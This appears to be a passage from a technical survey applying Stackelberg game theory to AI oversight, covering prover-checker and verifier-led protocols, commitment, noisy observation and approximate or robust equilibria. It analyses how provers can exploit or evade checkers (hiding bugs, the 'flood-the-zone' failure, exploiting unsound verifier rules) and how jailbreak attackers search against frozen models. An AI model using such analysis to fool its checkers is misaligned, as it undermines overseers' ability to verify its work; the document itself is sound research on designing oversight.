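If one checker is good against every prover (∃∀), then every prover has a checker that is good against it (∀∃). The converse doesn't hold. For example, with three modules and pure strategies, each prover hides its bug in one module and each checker opens one. The checker that opens the module with the bug always catches that prover, but no single checker catches all three provers.

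The advantage of following depends on whether the leader's policy has regularities that the follower can learn. Suppose the leader is a prover that hides a bug in one of a program's thousand modules, and the follower is a checker with time to open ten. A checker that picks modules at random finds the bug 1% of the time. If the prover always puts the bug in module 412, a checker trained on that prover's earlier programs can find it every time by opening that one module, even if it is no cleverer than the random checker. If the prover is equally likely to put the bug in any module, training doesn't help, and the checker's best reply also succeeds 1% of the time.

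Von Neumann's theorem also doesn't account for the computation needed to find and run a strategy. Even if a strategy that is good against every opponent exists, it may be too large to train or too slow to run, while a good reply to one known opponent is small and fast. A designer with limited computing power may then be able to offer only the ∀∃ guarantee, which has to be renewed because a checker built for one prover may fail against the next version of the same model. With an ∃∀ guarantee, a developer can build the checker once and use it on any prover.

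Outside zero-sum games, a leader's Stackelberg strategy is good only against followers that pursue the payoffs the game assigns them. If a reckless firm violates despite one inspection in five, the inspector gets −8.6. The most the inspector can guarantee against every firm is its maximin value. In any game, the leader's maximin value is no higher than its payoff in a Nash equilibrium, which is no higher than its Stackelberg value when the follower breaks ties in the leader's favour. For the inspector these values are −3, −1.25 and −0.2, while in a zero-sum game with full randomisation all three are equal. The gap between the maximin and Stackelberg values matters if a trained system might pursue something other than the reward its designers set.

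### The order of messages and the order of commitment

In a sequential protocol, the leader is the player that commits to a strategy first, even if the other player sends the first message. For example, a firm might decide each Monday whether to dump waste, and an inspector might decide each Tuesday whether to visit. The inspector is still the leader if it fixed and published its inspection rate in January. Bošanský and colleagues use an example with the same structure to show the value of signals. The follower acts at the top of the game tree and the leader acts below, but the leader has already committed to what it will do there.

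With language models, it is easy to confuse the order of messages with the order in which the two sides commit to whole strategies. *LLM-Stackelberg Games* (Zhu, 2025) treats a user who writes a jailbreak, a prompt meant to get around a model's safety training, as the leader because the user writes first. But the model's strategy comes before the attacker's, since its developer trained and released it before the attack, and the attacker can try thousands of prompts against it. A developer deciding how to train the model is therefore in the leader's position, even though the model responds second in every conversation.

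The distinction also separates Stackelberg equilibrium from subgame perfect equilibrium, in which every player acts optimally at every point in the game. Suppose the inspector always learns of a violation and then decides whether to prosecute. If the firm complies, both get 0. If it violates and the inspector doesn't prosecute, the inspector gets −3 and the firm gets 1. If the inspector prosecutes, court costs lower its payoff to −5, and the firm gets −4. After a violation, the inspector prefers −3 to −5, so it doesn't prosecute. The firm foresees this and violates, so the subgame perfect outcome is −3 for the inspector and 1 for the firm.

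An inspector that has committed to prosecuting deters the firm and gets 0. It never pays the court costs, because the firm never violates. Commitment thus lets the leader make threats that it would not want to carry out. As in the earlier examples, the follower cannot make such threats.

This is compatible with Eric Maskin's remark that von Stackelberg's model anticipated subgame perfect equilibrium, because the two claims concern different games. Conitzer explains that a leader's optimal mixed strategy is part of a subgame perfect equilibrium of an enlarged game, in which the leader first chooses its entire strategy and the follower then sees the choice and responds. In that game, the inspector doesn't decide anything after a violation, because it already chose its response in January. Conitzer argues that Stackelberg strategies still deserve separate study, even though one can define them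 in this roundabout way.

The enlarged game is usually the better description of an AI system with frozen weights. The system may reason at length before each message, but its weights determine how it reasons, and that way of reasoning is part of the policy its opponent faces. The ordinary game tree fits better if training rewards the system for choosing the best continuation from each point, because such training discourages threats that would lower the system's own payoff if carried out.

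### The premises of commit-then-respond

A Stackelberg equilibrium describes an actual protocol only if the leader fixes its policy first and cannot revise it afterwards, and the responder can observe that policy or train against it and is capable enough to find a good reply.

A developer can fix one policy first by training a model, freezing its weights and only then training the other model. If both models keep learning from each other's latest behaviour, neither has committed. Making the intended leader learn more slowly, so that the follower always has time to adapt, can fail to produce the Stackelberg outcome, because the leader may still not take into account how the follower will respond. Von Stackelberg's two firms show this. Suppose the leader slowly adjusts its output *a* in whatever direction would raise its earnings if the follower's output *b* stayed fixed, while the follower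 always keeps *b* at (12 − *a*)/2. The leader's earnings are *a*(12 − *a* − *b*), so it raises *a* only while 12 − 2*a* − *b* is positive. Substituting the follower's response turns that expression into 6 − 1.5*a*, so the leader stops at *a* = 4. It earns 16 there, as in simultaneous play, and never reaches the output of 6 that it would choose if it committed first.

The observation premise is that the follower knows the leader's policy, which is hard to infer from a single message. Suppose a coding system reports "no bugs". A reviewer can accept the report, with a loss of 5 if it is false, or check the code, with a loss of 1. If 90% of such reports from this system are true, accepting has an average loss of 0.5, so it is better than checking. If only half are true, accepting has an average loss of 2.5, so checking is better. The message is the same in both cases, so the reviewer needs to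 know the system's policy to choose well. Zhu notes that a follower in practice usually sees a realised action and not the leader's mixed strategy. Training can fill this gap, because a reviewer that has learned from thousands of the system's reports has in effect observed how reliable they are, even if it sees only one at a time.

The leader's calculation is unreliable when the follower is too weak to find a good reply. An inspector that visits one day in five averages −4.4 against a firm that ignores the inspection rate and violates half the time, while one that visits every day averages −2. The strategy that was best against a capable firm is therefore the worse of the two. In an oversight protocol, the harm depends on which party follows. A weak prover may fail to convince the verifier of something true, and a weak critic may overlook a flaw in a false argument.

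The leader also has to know the follower's objective. The designers of a protocol know the reward because they wrote it, but they cannot be sure that the trained system pursues it. In Zhu's model, the leader instead conjectures a model of the follower, chosen from a given family, and optimises against it. In equilibrium, the conjecture must be the member of that family that best matches the follower's actual behaviour.

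The last premise, that the leader cannot revise its choice, is stronger than necessary. Suppose the leading firm can commit only to a minimum output, after which both firms choose simultaneously. With a minimum of 5, the leader would like to produce less but can't, the follower produces 3.5, and the leader earns 17.5. With a minimum of 6, the leader earns the full 18. A minimum is enough because the leader is tempted only to produce less. The inspector is likewise tempted only to inspect less, especially after a year without violations, so a rule that allowed it to add inspections but not drop them would protect its commitment. Developers who update a deployed verifier could use the same kind of rule, allowing updates that make it check more and forbidding those that make it check less.

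### Noisy observation

Models of commitment assume both that one player moves first and that the other sees its move perfectly. Economists have questioned the second assumption in particular. *Commitment and observability in games* (Bagwell, 1995) separated the two assumptions and found that even slight noise in the observation eliminates the advantage of moving first.

*Finding all equilibria of a two-player game* (Turocy, 2016) works through Bagwell's example with the payoffs below. The labels describe a market in which a leading firm can expand or hold its output, and a rival can yield or stand firm.

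| | Follower yields | Follower stands firm |
|---|---|---|
| Leader expands | 5, 2 | 3, 1 |
| Leader holds | 6, 3 | 4, 4 |

Holding is better for the leader whatever the follower does, so when both move at once, the leader holds, the follower stands firm, and each gets 4. If the follower sees the leader's move before choosing, the leader expands, the follower yields, and the leader gets 5.

If the follower sees only a signal of the leader's move, and the signal is right 99% of the time, the only equilibrium in pure strategies is the one from simultaneous play, in which the leader holds and the follower stands firm whatever the signal. There is no equilibrium in which the leader always expands, because the follower would then be certain that the leader had expanded, and would dismiss any signal to the contrary as an error and yield. The leader could then do better by holding, for a payoff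 of 6 instead of 5. The same argument works if the signal is right 99.99% of the time.

Van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, replied that this conclusion depends on considering only pure strategies. The game also has equilibria in mixed strategies, and one of them is always close to the Stackelberg equilibrium when the noise is small. With a signal that is right 99% of the time, the example has three equilibria:

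| Equilibrium | Leader expands | Follower yields after an "expanded" signal | Follower yields after a "held" signal | Leader's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure | never | never | never | 4 |
| Low commitment | 1% | 51% | never | 4.01 |
| High commitment | 99% | always | 49% | 4.99 |

In the high-commitment equilibrium, the leader holds just often enough to make the signal informative. A "held" signal means either that the leader expanded and the signal was wrong, or that the leader held and the signal was right. Each case has a probability of 0.99 × 0.01, so after a "held" signal the follower is indifferent between yielding and not yielding. The follower then yields 49% of the time, which makes the leader indifferent between expanding and holding. If the signal is wrong with probability *ε*, the leader expands with probability 1 − *ε*, and the follower yields after a "held" signal with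 probability (1 − 4*ε*)/(2 − 4*ε*). As *ε* approaches zero, the leader's payoff approaches 5. Turocy finds such an equilibrium whenever the signal is right at least three quarters of the time, and at exactly three quarters the leader still gets 4.5.

The reply shows that commitment can survive noise, but not that players will reach the high-commitment equilibrium instead of one of the other two. Van Damme and Hurkens offer a theory of equilibrium selection that picks the high-commitment one. *Perfect versus imperfect observability* (Huck and Müller, 1998) reports an experiment on this question, in which economics students in Berlin played a very similar game. Each of three groups had 20 leaders and 20 followers, who played five rounds and never met the same opponent twice. The table gives the number of leaders, out of 20, who chose the move corresponding to "expand".

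| Signal accuracy | Round 1 | Round 3 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 15 | 17 | 14 |
| 99% | 13 | 18 | 19 |
| 90% | 7 | 9 | 14 |

With slight noise, nearly all the leaders ended up playing as though their moves were visible. With 10% noise, most began by holding, as Bagwell's argument predicts, but held less often as they gained experience. Huck and Müller suspect that the decline in the group without noise came from boredom, since the students had understood the game by the second round. Twenty pairs per group is a small sample, but play in the noisy groups moved away from Bagwell's prediction.

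Bagwell's argument also relies on the leader never making mistakes. Suppose a leader that means to expand accidentally holds 2% of the time, while the signal is wrong 1% of the time. A "held" signal is then right about two times in three, and the follower should stand firm when it sees one. This means the leader does best by trying to expand every time, so the Stackelberg outcome is again an equilibrium, apart from the occasional mistake. Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger (1996), in *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games*, give a more general result for games with several leaders and followers. In generic games, at least one subgame perfect outcome of the game without noise is the limit of equilibrium outcomes as the noise shrinks. They stress that the payoffs must be generic, so exact ties can again be a problem.

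Commitment can also lose its value when observing the leader is costly. *The Fragility of Commitment* finds that if the follower has to pay even a small amount to observe the leader's action, equilibrium payoffs in many standard games are the same as if the action were invisible. A follower that is sure what the leader has done won't pay to check, so the leader has no reason to keep its commitment. The same paper finds that the value of commitment returns if the players are not fully rational and choose better actions more often, but not always the best one. *Sequential Contests When the Precision of Observation Is Endogenous* (Pelosse, 2024) lets the follower decide how precise a signal to buy, and finds a mixed equilibrium that fully preserves the value of commitment.

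These objections are weaker against a protocol in which one system trains against another's frozen policy. Bagwell's follower gets one noisy signal about one move, and can dismiss it because it is already certain what the leader did. A system in training starts without that certainty and gets many signals about the same policy. If each signal is wrong 1% of the time, about 990 of 1,000 signals will show expansion when the leader always expands, compared with about 10 when it always holds, so the system can learn the policy despite this much noise.

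The objections apply again once training ends. If the leader's developer then changes the leader's policy, the follower still acts on what it learned about the old one and may dismiss odd messages as errors. Testing the leader again costs money, and the follower's developer has little reason to pay for it if it feels sure nothing has changed. Publishing a cryptographic fingerprint of the leader's frozen weights would make part of this check cheap, because anyone with access to the deployed weights could confirm that they match the ones the follower trained against.

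## Approximate Stackelberg equilibrium

Even a follower that knows the leader's policy exactly may not find the best reply to it. Training usually stops before a system reaches the highest reward available, and finding the exact optimum can take more computation than anyone has. A developer also couldn't confirm that a system had found it, because measured payoffs are averages over a limited number of plays. If payoffs lie between −1 and 1, an average over 10,000 plays can have a standard error of 0.01, which is too large to reliably distinguish two strategies whose expected payoffs differ by less than that. Results about trained systems therefore need a notion of equilibrium that allows each player a small error.

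### The two conditions

Brown-Cohen and colleagues use an α-approximate Stackelberg equilibrium, where α is the largest error allowed. As in the exact version, it consists of a leader strategy *x*\* and a response rule *r*. It has to satisfy two inequalities:

- *F*(*x*, *r*(*x*)) ≥ *F*(*x*, *y*) − α for every leader strategy *x* and every follower strategy *y*
- *L*(*x*\*, *r*(*x*\*)) ≥ *L*(*x*, *r*(*x*)) − α for every leader strategy *x*

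The first inequality requires the follower's reply to every leader strategy, including those the leader never uses, to be within α of a best response. This limits empty threats, because the follower can threaten to respond badly to some *x* only if carrying out the threat would lower its own payoff by at most α.

The second inequality means that the leader's payoff is within α of the best it could get against this particular rule, including the rule's mistakes. It doesn't compare that payoff with *V*, the leader's value against a perfect follower, and how close the two are depends on the game.

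Both inequalities also consider only the strategies the protocol permits. If the protocol permits only models of a certain size, a follower's payoff can be within α of the best such model's and still be far below what a larger model would achieve.

### Zero-sum games

In a zero-sum game, the leader's payoff in an approximate equilibrium is always close to *V*. Let *v*(*x*) be the smallest value of *L*(*x*, *y*) over all follower strategies *y*, which is what *x* guarantees the leader. The largest *v*(*x*) is *V*. Since *F* = −*L*, the first inequality becomes *L*(*x*, *r*(*x*)) ≤ *v*(*x*) + α. The leader also can't get less than *v*(*x*), so for every *x*

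*v*(*x*) ≤ *L*(*x*, *r*(*x*)) ≤ *v*(*x*) + α

Three bounds follow:

- The leader gets at most *V* + α, because *L*(*x*\*, *r*(*x*\*)) ≤ *v*(*x*\*) + α and *v*(*x*\*) ≤ *V*.
- The leader gets at least *V* − α. Some strategy *x*° guarantees *V*, so *L*(*x*°, *r*(*x*°)) ≥ *V*, and by the second inequality *x*\* does at most α worse than *x*° against the same rule.
- The leader's strategy guarantees at least *V* − 2α against any follower, because *v*(*x*\*) ≥ *L*(*x*\*, *r*(*x*\*)) − α ≥ *V* − 2α.

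The third bound is lower than the second because a better follower could replace the current one. In the game where a prover hides a bug in one of three modules and a checker opens one, the checker's value is 10/30. Suppose the checker opens the modules with probabilities 8/30, 9/30 and 13/30, and the prover hides the bug in the second. The checker scores 9/30. The prover could have reduced this to 8/30 by choosing the first module, so its error is 1/30. If the prover would respond perfectly to any other strategy, the checker could have scored at most 10/30, so its error is also 1/30. If a better prover then uses the first module, the checker's score drops to 8/30, which is exactly *V* − 2α with α = 1/30.

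These bounds do not depend on von Neumann's theorem, so they hold even if the players cannot randomise. In that case, *V* is the leader's maximin value over its allowed strategies. A later section derives how small α must be for the bounds to be useful in analysing a debate.

### Games that are not zero-sum

A follower's mistakes can only help the leader in a zero-sum game, but in other games a mistake that barely reduces the follower's payoff can greatly reduce the leader's.

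Suppose a developer pays a critic for bug reports, and the critic can report either a serious bug or a trivial one. Under any payment scheme the developer can commit to, the critic earns 0.01 more for the serious bug. The developer gets 10 from a report of the serious bug and 0 from a report of the trivial one, so its value *V* is 10. But α = 0.01 allows the critic to report the trivial bug every time. The developer then gets 0 whatever it commits to, so it satisfies the second inequality too, and the pair is an approximate equilibrium. A smaller α would rule this out, but the same problem would arise in a game where the critic's preference was also smaller. The developer's payoff in an approximate equilibrium therefore has no lower bound of the form *V* − 2α, or even *V* − 1,000α, that holds for every game.

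The inspector in the inspection game is better off than this developer, because it can strengthen the firm's preference for complying by inspecting more often. Suppose the firm may choose any action that earns it within 0.1 of its best payoff. Violating earns 1 − 5*p* and complying earns 0, so the firm may do either when *p* is between 0.18 and 0.22.

| Inspection probability | Firm's gain from violating | Actions within 0.1 of the best | Inspector's worst payoff |
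|---|---|---|---|
| 0.17 | 0.15 | violate | −8.81 |
| 0.201 | −0.005 | either | −8.59 |
| 0.21 | −0.05 | either | −8.53 |
| 0.22 | −0.1 | either | −8.46 |
| 0.221 | −0.105 | comply | −0.221 |
| 0.25 | −0.25 | comply | −0.25 |

An inspection rate of 0.201 is enough to deter a perfect best-responder, but the firm here, which best-responds only approximately, may still violate, leaving the inspector with a payoff of −8.59. A rate just above 0.22 deters this firm too and gives the inspector a payoff of about −0.22.

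No 0.1-approximate equilibrium gives the inspector −8.59, though. If the firm's rule is to violate at every rate up to 0.22, the inspector could get almost −0.22 by inspecting at a rate just above 0.22, so staying at 0.201 breaks the second inequality. As long as the firm picks a single action for each *p*, the inspector's payoff in these equilibria is between −0.32 and −0.18. The inspector risks −8.59 only if it fixes its rate before learning how the firm behaves.

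Inspecting with probability *p* = 0.23 is less safe if the firm can mix its actions. The first inequality limits the follower's average loss, so it also allows a firm that usually complies but sometimes makes a larger mistake. Each violation lowers the firm's expected payoff by 0.15, so the firm can violate two thirds of the time and lose only 0.1 on average. The inspector's average payoff is then −5.67. Against such firms, the inspector can guarantee at most about −0.86, by inspecting 61% of the time, and even then the firm may violate about one day in twenty.

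An AI system's payoff is also an average over many inputs. In a debate with payoffs between −1 and 1, a follower within 0.01 of its best response could completely lose one question in 200 that it could have completely won. Since debate is zero-sum, those mistakes benefit the leader.

### Mixed commitments that sit on a tie

The inspector is vulnerable because its best commitment leaves the firm indifferent. In *Pure or Unstable*, Bulinski, White and Nguyen (2026) prove that this is normally true of a leader whose best commitment is mixed. They call a strong Stackelberg equilibrium, in which the follower breaks ties in the leader's favour, unstable if the follower has another best response to the same commitment that gives the leader strictly less. The equilibrium with an inspection rate of 1/5 is unstable, since the inspector's payoff falls by 8.4 if the firm chooses its other best response.

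Their main results concern games in which both players have finitely many actions:

- For any fixed follower payoffs and almost all leader payoffs, the leader's optimal strategy is unique, and it is either pure, or mixed and unstable.
- For almost all pairs of leader and follower payoffs, the leader's optimal strategy is unique, and it is either pure and stable, or mixed and unstable.

"Almost all" here means that the exceptions have measure zero, so a game whose payoffs are drawn at random from a continuous distribution is an exception with probability zero.

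The proof starts from the geometry of the linear programs. If the leader's optimal strategy is unique and mixed, the follower is indifferent between at least two actions. The leader's payoffs from any two of these actions are weighted sums of different random numbers, so the payoffs are equal with probability zero.

Bulinski and colleagues illustrate this with a game in which each player has two actions and the follower gets 1 for matching the leader's action and 0 otherwise. If the leader plays its first action with probability *p*, the follower plays its own first action when *p* is above 1/2 and its second when *p* is below 1/2. The leader's payoff changes linearly on either side of 1/2, so the leader does best when *p* is 0, 1/2 or 1. An equilibrium at 1/2 is stable only if the leader's two payoffs when the follower plays its first action have the same sum as the two when the follower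 plays its second. If the leader's four payoffs are independent and uniform over the same range, the optimum is at 1/2 in about 40% of games, and practically all of those equilibria are unstable.

The gap is also unlikely to be tiny. If the leader's payoffs are drawn uniformly between −*W* and *W*, the probability that the optimum is mixed with a gap of at most *g* is no more than a constant times *g*/*W*, where the constant depends only on the numbers of actions.

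In almost all games the leader can still approach *V* by moving slightly off the tie, so these theorems don't imply that leaders should avoid randomising. If the inspector inspects with probability 1/5 + *e*, its payoff falls by *e*, and the firm loses 5*e* by violating. If the firm might take any action that lowers its own payoff by up to α, the inspector therefore needs a margin *e* of just over α/5 to rule out a violation. The same margin protects the inspector from small errors about the firm's payoffs.

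Zero-sum games are an exception because ties between the follower's best responses don't harm the leader, so every strong Stackelberg equilibrium is stable. This doesn't contradict the theorems, since zero-sum games have measure zero among all games. A zero-sum debate therefore avoids this instability, but a game between a prover and a verifier with partly shared interests may not.

Pass-or-fail rewards can make even a pure commitment unstable. The second result, that a pure optimum is almost always stable, assumes that the follower's payoffs are generic as well. Bulinski and colleagues also consider satisfaction games, in which the follower gets 1 if its original payoff reaches a threshold and 0 otherwise. These payoffs aren't generic, because they contain many exact ties. If a critic gets 1 for any valid bug report, for example, it has no reason to prefer a serious bug to a trivial one,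 even if the developer hasn't randomised anything.

### Planning for the worst near-best response

A leader that doesn't know what mistakes the follower will make can choose the commitment that does best in the worst case. Gan, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Stackelberg Equilibria*, define the leader's payoff in a δ-robust Stackelberg equilibrium as

max over all *x* of [ min over *j* in BR_δ(*x*) of *L*(*x*, *j*) ]

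where BR_δ(*x*) contains every action that earns the follower *less than* δ below its best payoff. The α-approximate leader does well against one particular rule, while this leader prepares for every rule whose replies stay within the tolerance.

The words "less than" ensure that an equilibrium exists. With δ = 0.1, a firm that faces an inspection rate of 0.22 would lose exactly 0.1 by violating, so it complies, and the inspector's robust choice is 0.22. If the definition used "at most δ" instead, the firm could violate at 0.22, so the inspector would have to stay above that rate, and no rate would be optimal. Gan and colleagues prove that with the strict version an equilibrium exists in every game for every positive δ.

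As δ grows, the leader's robust payoff never rises, and it always lies between the maximin value and *V*. In the inspection game it changes as follows.

| Tolerance δ | Robust inspection probability | Inspector's guaranteed payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (ties in the inspector's favour) | 0.20 | −0.20 |
| 0.1 | 0.22 | −0.22 |
| 0.5 | 0.30 | −0.30 |
| 1.5 | 0.50 | −0.50 |
| 4 | 1 | −1 |
| above 4 | 1 | −3 |

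If the firm may accept a loss of more than 4 relative to its best response, even certain inspection may fail to deter it, so the inspector gets only its maximin value. How gradually a leader's payoff falls as this tolerated loss grows depends on what Gan and colleagues call the inducibility gap. This is the largest number Δ such that, for each follower action, the leader has some commitment that makes the action better for the follower than any other by at least Δ. The inspector can make complying better by 4 if it always inspects, and violating better by 1 if it never does, so Δ = 1, the smaller of the two.

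If the leader's payoffs lie between 0 and 1 and δ is smaller than Δ, the robust payoff is at least *V* − δ/Δ. Gan and colleagues prove this by mixing the leader's ordinary optimal commitment with another, used with probability δ/Δ, that makes the same reply better than any other by at least Δ. The follower then prefers that reply by at least δ, so no other reply is within its tolerance. Certain inspection makes compliance better by 4, so the inspector can use 4 in place of Δ. It plays its usual strategy with probability 0.975 and inspects for certain with probability 0.025, so its overall probability of inspecting is 0.975 × 0.2 + 0.025 = 0.22.

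The same construction limits how much the leader can lose in an α-approximate equilibrium. If α is below Δ, the follower replies with single actions, and payoffs lie between 0 and 1, then the leader gets at least *V* − α/Δ − α, because it could always have used the mixed-in commitment. The developer in the bug-report example has no such guarantee, because it cannot make the critic prefer the serious bug by more than 0.01.

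A robust commitment is much harder to compute than an ordinary one. Gan and colleagues show that, with *n* follower actions, it is NP-hard even to find a strategy within 1/(2*n*) of the best robust payoff. Their exact method takes time that grows like 2 to the power *n*, and they also give a faster approximate one. The ordinary Stackelberg strategy and the maximin strategy are easier to compute, but in one of their games both fall at least 1/4 short of the robust payoff, on a scale from 0 to 1.

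The robust definition applies whatever the reason for the follower's mistakes. A leader with more specific information can be less cautious. It can use a quantal response model, which assigns each follower action a probability that rises with its payoff, or it can assume that the follower responds perfectly but has uncertain payoffs. Kroer, Farina and Sandholm (2017), in *Robust Stackelberg Equilibria in Extensive-Form Games and Extension to Limited Lookahead*, choose the commitment that is best under the least favourable payoffs in a given set. If an undetected violation is worth between 0.9 and 1.1 to the firm, the inspector needs an inspection rate of 1.1/5.1, or about 0.216. This is slightly less than the 0.22 needed to guard against every mistake that loses the firm less than 0.1. The paper also models a follower that looks only a few moves ahead and judges the positions it reaches by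 a rule of thumb, which the leader may not know exactly.

With several followers, even their exact equilibrium can be hard to predict. In *Stackelberg Games with a Robust Leader*, Li, Zhang and Zhu (2026) point out that a small change in the leader's strategy can sharply change the set of equilibria among the followers, and that this set may be empty. They therefore let the followers play any ε-equilibrium, take the worst one for the leader, and define the leader's value as the limit as ε shrinks to zero. In the inspection game this limit is −0.2. If the firm can also comply with messy records without lowering its own payoff, the limit is −2.2, because every positive ε allows the messy records.

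### Separate tolerances and regret

A single α gives both players the same tolerance, but their errors often differ in cause and size. In *Neural Interactive Proofs* (Hammond and Adam-Day, 2024), each player has its own tolerance, and the leader assumes the followers will play whichever of their possible equilibria is worst for the leader. *Mean Field Stackelberg Game for Production and Carbon Emission Reduction* (2026) models one leader with no error and many followers whose tolerance shrinks to zero as their number grows.

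Giving the leader some tolerance can also ensure that an equilibrium exists. *Optimization frameworks and sensitivity analysis of Stackelberg mean-field games* (2022) interprets the followers' tolerance as their distance from perfect rationality, and shows that an equilibrium exists for any distance as long as the leader's tolerance is positive. For example, an inspector has no best inspection rate if the follower breaks ties against it, but with a tolerance of 0.001 it can choose a rate of 0.201.

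Separate errors arise when the players learn from data. *No-Regret Learning for Stackelberg Equilibrium Computation in Newsvendor Pricing Games* (2024) gives the follower's response its own error term, and notes that a follower may deviate deliberately to influence the leader. A small tolerance covers such manipulation only if the follower loses little payoff by deviating. *Sample-Efficient Learning of Stackelberg Equilibria in General-Sum Games* (2021) studies learning from noisy samples of both players' payoffs. Its guarantee falls short of the leader's value by a gap that disappears if, for every leader action, the follower's best reply beats its second-best by more than the estimation error.

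Other definitions measure each player's regret, the difference between the best payoff it could have had and the payoff it gets. *A Stackelberg Framework for Resource-Aware LLM Agents* (Wang, 2026) applies regret to a system in which a controller, the leader, commits to a quality target and a subsidy for computing costs. A language-model agent, the follower, then decides how much context, prompting and tool use to devote to the task. The follower's regret is measured against its best reply to the leader's actual policy. The leader's regret is the difference in payoff between its best policy and its actual one, assuming that the follower responds perfectly to each and breaks ties in the leader's favour.

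Small regrets therefore don't ensure a good payoff for the leader. If the inspector visits one day in five and the firm violates, both have zero regret, because the inspector has chosen the best rate against a firm that best-responds and breaks ties in the inspector's favour, and the firm has chosen a best response. The inspector still gets −8.6. With α = 0, Brown-Cohen and colleagues' definition excludes this pair, because the inspector could do better against the firm's actual rule by inspecting slightly more. Wang acknowledges that the leader's actual payoff can differ from the one used to compute its regret, but makes no claim about how much.

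Wang also bounds how much regret can grow when a policy moves from a simulator to real use. If the simulator's error in a player's relevant payoffs is at most ε, that player's regret rises by at most 2ε. The leader's relevant payoff assumes that the follower responds perfectly, so a small error in the follower's payoff can cause a large error in the leader's by changing that response. Suppose an undetected violation is worth 1 to the firm in the simulator but 1.05 in reality. The error in the firm's payoff is then at most 0.05. But at an inspection rate of 1/5, the real firm violates while the simulated firm complies, so the error in the inspector's payoff is 8.4.

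In an experiment with 300 evaluated turns, Wang's controller cut average token costs by 17.4% relative to a conservative baseline, with no statistically significant change in quality. The experiment didn't estimate either player's regret, so it doesn't show how close the two policies were to an equilibrium.

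## Protocols in which the verifier commits first

The people who build an oversight protocol control its verifier, so they can freeze it and let any prover respond. Anil and colleagues analyse a simple game in which the order of commitment determines whether the protocol works. The verifier must answer a yes-or-no question about an input, such as whether a piece of code is correct. The prover sees the input and sends one message, and the verifier then states a probability that the answer is "yes". The verifier is rewarded for being right, while the prover is rewarded for a "yes" whatever the truth.

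Each player tries to minimise its loss. The verifier's loss is −log₂ of the probability it assigns to the right answer, and the prover's is −log₂ of the probability the verifier assigns to "yes". If the verifier assigns the right answer a probability of 1, its loss is 0. If it assigns 1/2, its loss is 1, and if it assigns 0, its loss is infinite.

Anil and colleagues assume that the verifier has at least one complete and sound rule available, and work out which versions of the game lead the players to such a rule.

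### The erasure example

The main example borrows the binary erasure channel from information theory, a line that either delivers a bit correctly or erases it. The input is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the right answer is "yes" if it is 1. The verifier sees only the prover's message. The prover can send token 0 only when the input is 0 and token 1 only when the input is 1, so token 1 proves that the answer is "yes". The prover can also send a blank, token 2, whatever the input is.

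If the prover leads, it has no reason to send token 0, which would prove that the answer is "no". It chooses only how often to certify an input of 1, and the verifier responds by reporting the true probability of "yes" given what it has received.

| Share of "yes" inputs the prover certifies | Verifier's probability of "yes" after a blank | Average probability of "yes" | Verifier's loss | Prover's loss |
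|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 1 |
| 50% | 1/3 | 1/2 | 0.69 | 1.19 |
| 90% | 1/11 | 1/2 | 0.24 | 1.90 |
| 100% | 0 | 1/2 | 0 | infinite |

The prover does best by always sending a blank, which leaves the verifier to guess. The prover cannot raise the average probability of "yes", because if the verifier reports true probabilities, that average equals the share of cases in which "yes" is right. Certificates only spread the reports out, and the logarithm falls more for low reports than it rises for high ones. Anil and colleagues call this failure "flood-the-zone", after the media tactic of putting out so much disinformation that people can no longer tell what is true.

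The result depends on how the game measures success. If the prover's loss were one minus the probability of "yes", every row would give it a loss of 1/2, and it would be as willing to certify as to stay silent. If the verifier had to give a definite "yes" or "no", and said "yes" when undecided, silence would again be best for the prover, because it would get a "yes" every time.

Now suppose the verifier leads and commits to saying "yes" after token 1 and "no" after anything else. The verifier is then always right. When the input is 1, the prover sends token 1 because that is the only way to get a "yes". When the input is 0, the prover cannot send token 1, so the verifier says "no" whatever the prover does.

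The infinite losses can leave the prover with no incentive to certify. If the prover chooses its policy before it sees the input, it expects an infinite loss on half of its inputs, so its average loss is infinite even if it certifies every input of 1. It is then indifferent between all its policies, including always sending a blank. Like the inspector, the verifier can avoid the tie by changing its policy slightly. If it gives "yes" a probability of 0.99 after token 1 and 0.01 otherwise, its own loss is only 0.014, and the prover strictly prefers to certify when it can. Anil and colleagues smooth the verifier's labels in training, which has the same effect. The problem also disappears if the prover chooses after seeing the input, because its losses on other inputs then don't affect its choice.

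If both players choose at the same time, this good outcome is still a Nash equilibrium, but so is a useless one in which the prover always sends a blank and the verifier always reports 1/2. Neither player gains by changing strategy alone, because the verifier ignores the prover's messages and the prover never sends a token worth trusting. Anil and colleagues call this the coordination problem. A verifier that leads avoids it, because the prover will respond to the new rule. Random exploration would also help in so small a game, since a prover that occasionally sends token 1 gives the verifier a reason to trust that token, but in harder problems a random message is almost never a valid proof.

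### Eight orderings and three theorems

The verifier can choose its strategy first, the prover can choose first, or they can choose at the same time. The players may learn the particular problem they face, which Anil and colleagues call the instance, before, between or after those choices. This makes eight possible orderings.

| Order of events | Is every complete and sound protocol an equilibrium? | Is every equilibrium complete and sound? | Failure |
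|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier, prover, instance | yes | yes | none |
| Verifier, instance, prover | yes | yes | none |
| Both together, then instance | yes | no | coordination problem |
| Prover, verifier, instance | no | no | flood-the-zone |
| Prover, instance, verifier | no | no | trivial verifier |
| Instance, verifier, prover | no | no | trivial verifier |
| Instance, prover, verifier | no | no | trivial verifier |
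| Instance, then both together | no | no | trivial verifier |

A trivial verifier knows the problem before it chooses its strategy. It can choose "always say yes" or "always say no", whichever is right for that problem, without checking anything. A developer would get the same result by fitting a new verifier to each question using the answer key.

Theorem 1 covers the orderings in which the prover leads. Anil and colleagues use a single counterexample, the erasure game, to show that equilibrium is neither necessary nor sufficient for a good protocol. The protocol is complete and sound if the prover certifies every input of 1, but a prover that leads prefers to stay silent. Silence is an equilibrium in which the verifier has to guess. The theorem applies to these payoffs, so it doesn't rule out a prover-led protocol with different rewards, such as the debate in the next section.

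Theorem 2 covers a verifier that commits to its rule before learning the instance. In this setting, the equilibria are exactly the complete and sound protocols. A complete and sound rule gives the verifier zero loss, so it has no reason to change the rule, and the prover already gets every "yes" the rule allows. Conversely, a rule that is incomplete or unsound cannot be part of an equilibrium. If it is incomplete, there is an input on which "yes" is correct but no prover can obtain it. If it is unsound, there is an input on which some message obtains an incorrect "yes", and a best-responding prover will send that message. In both cases the verifier makes errors it could avoid by committing to a complete and sound rule, which the theorem assumes is available. This argument requires a prover that exploits every flaw in the rule, so the caveat about infinite losses applies here too.

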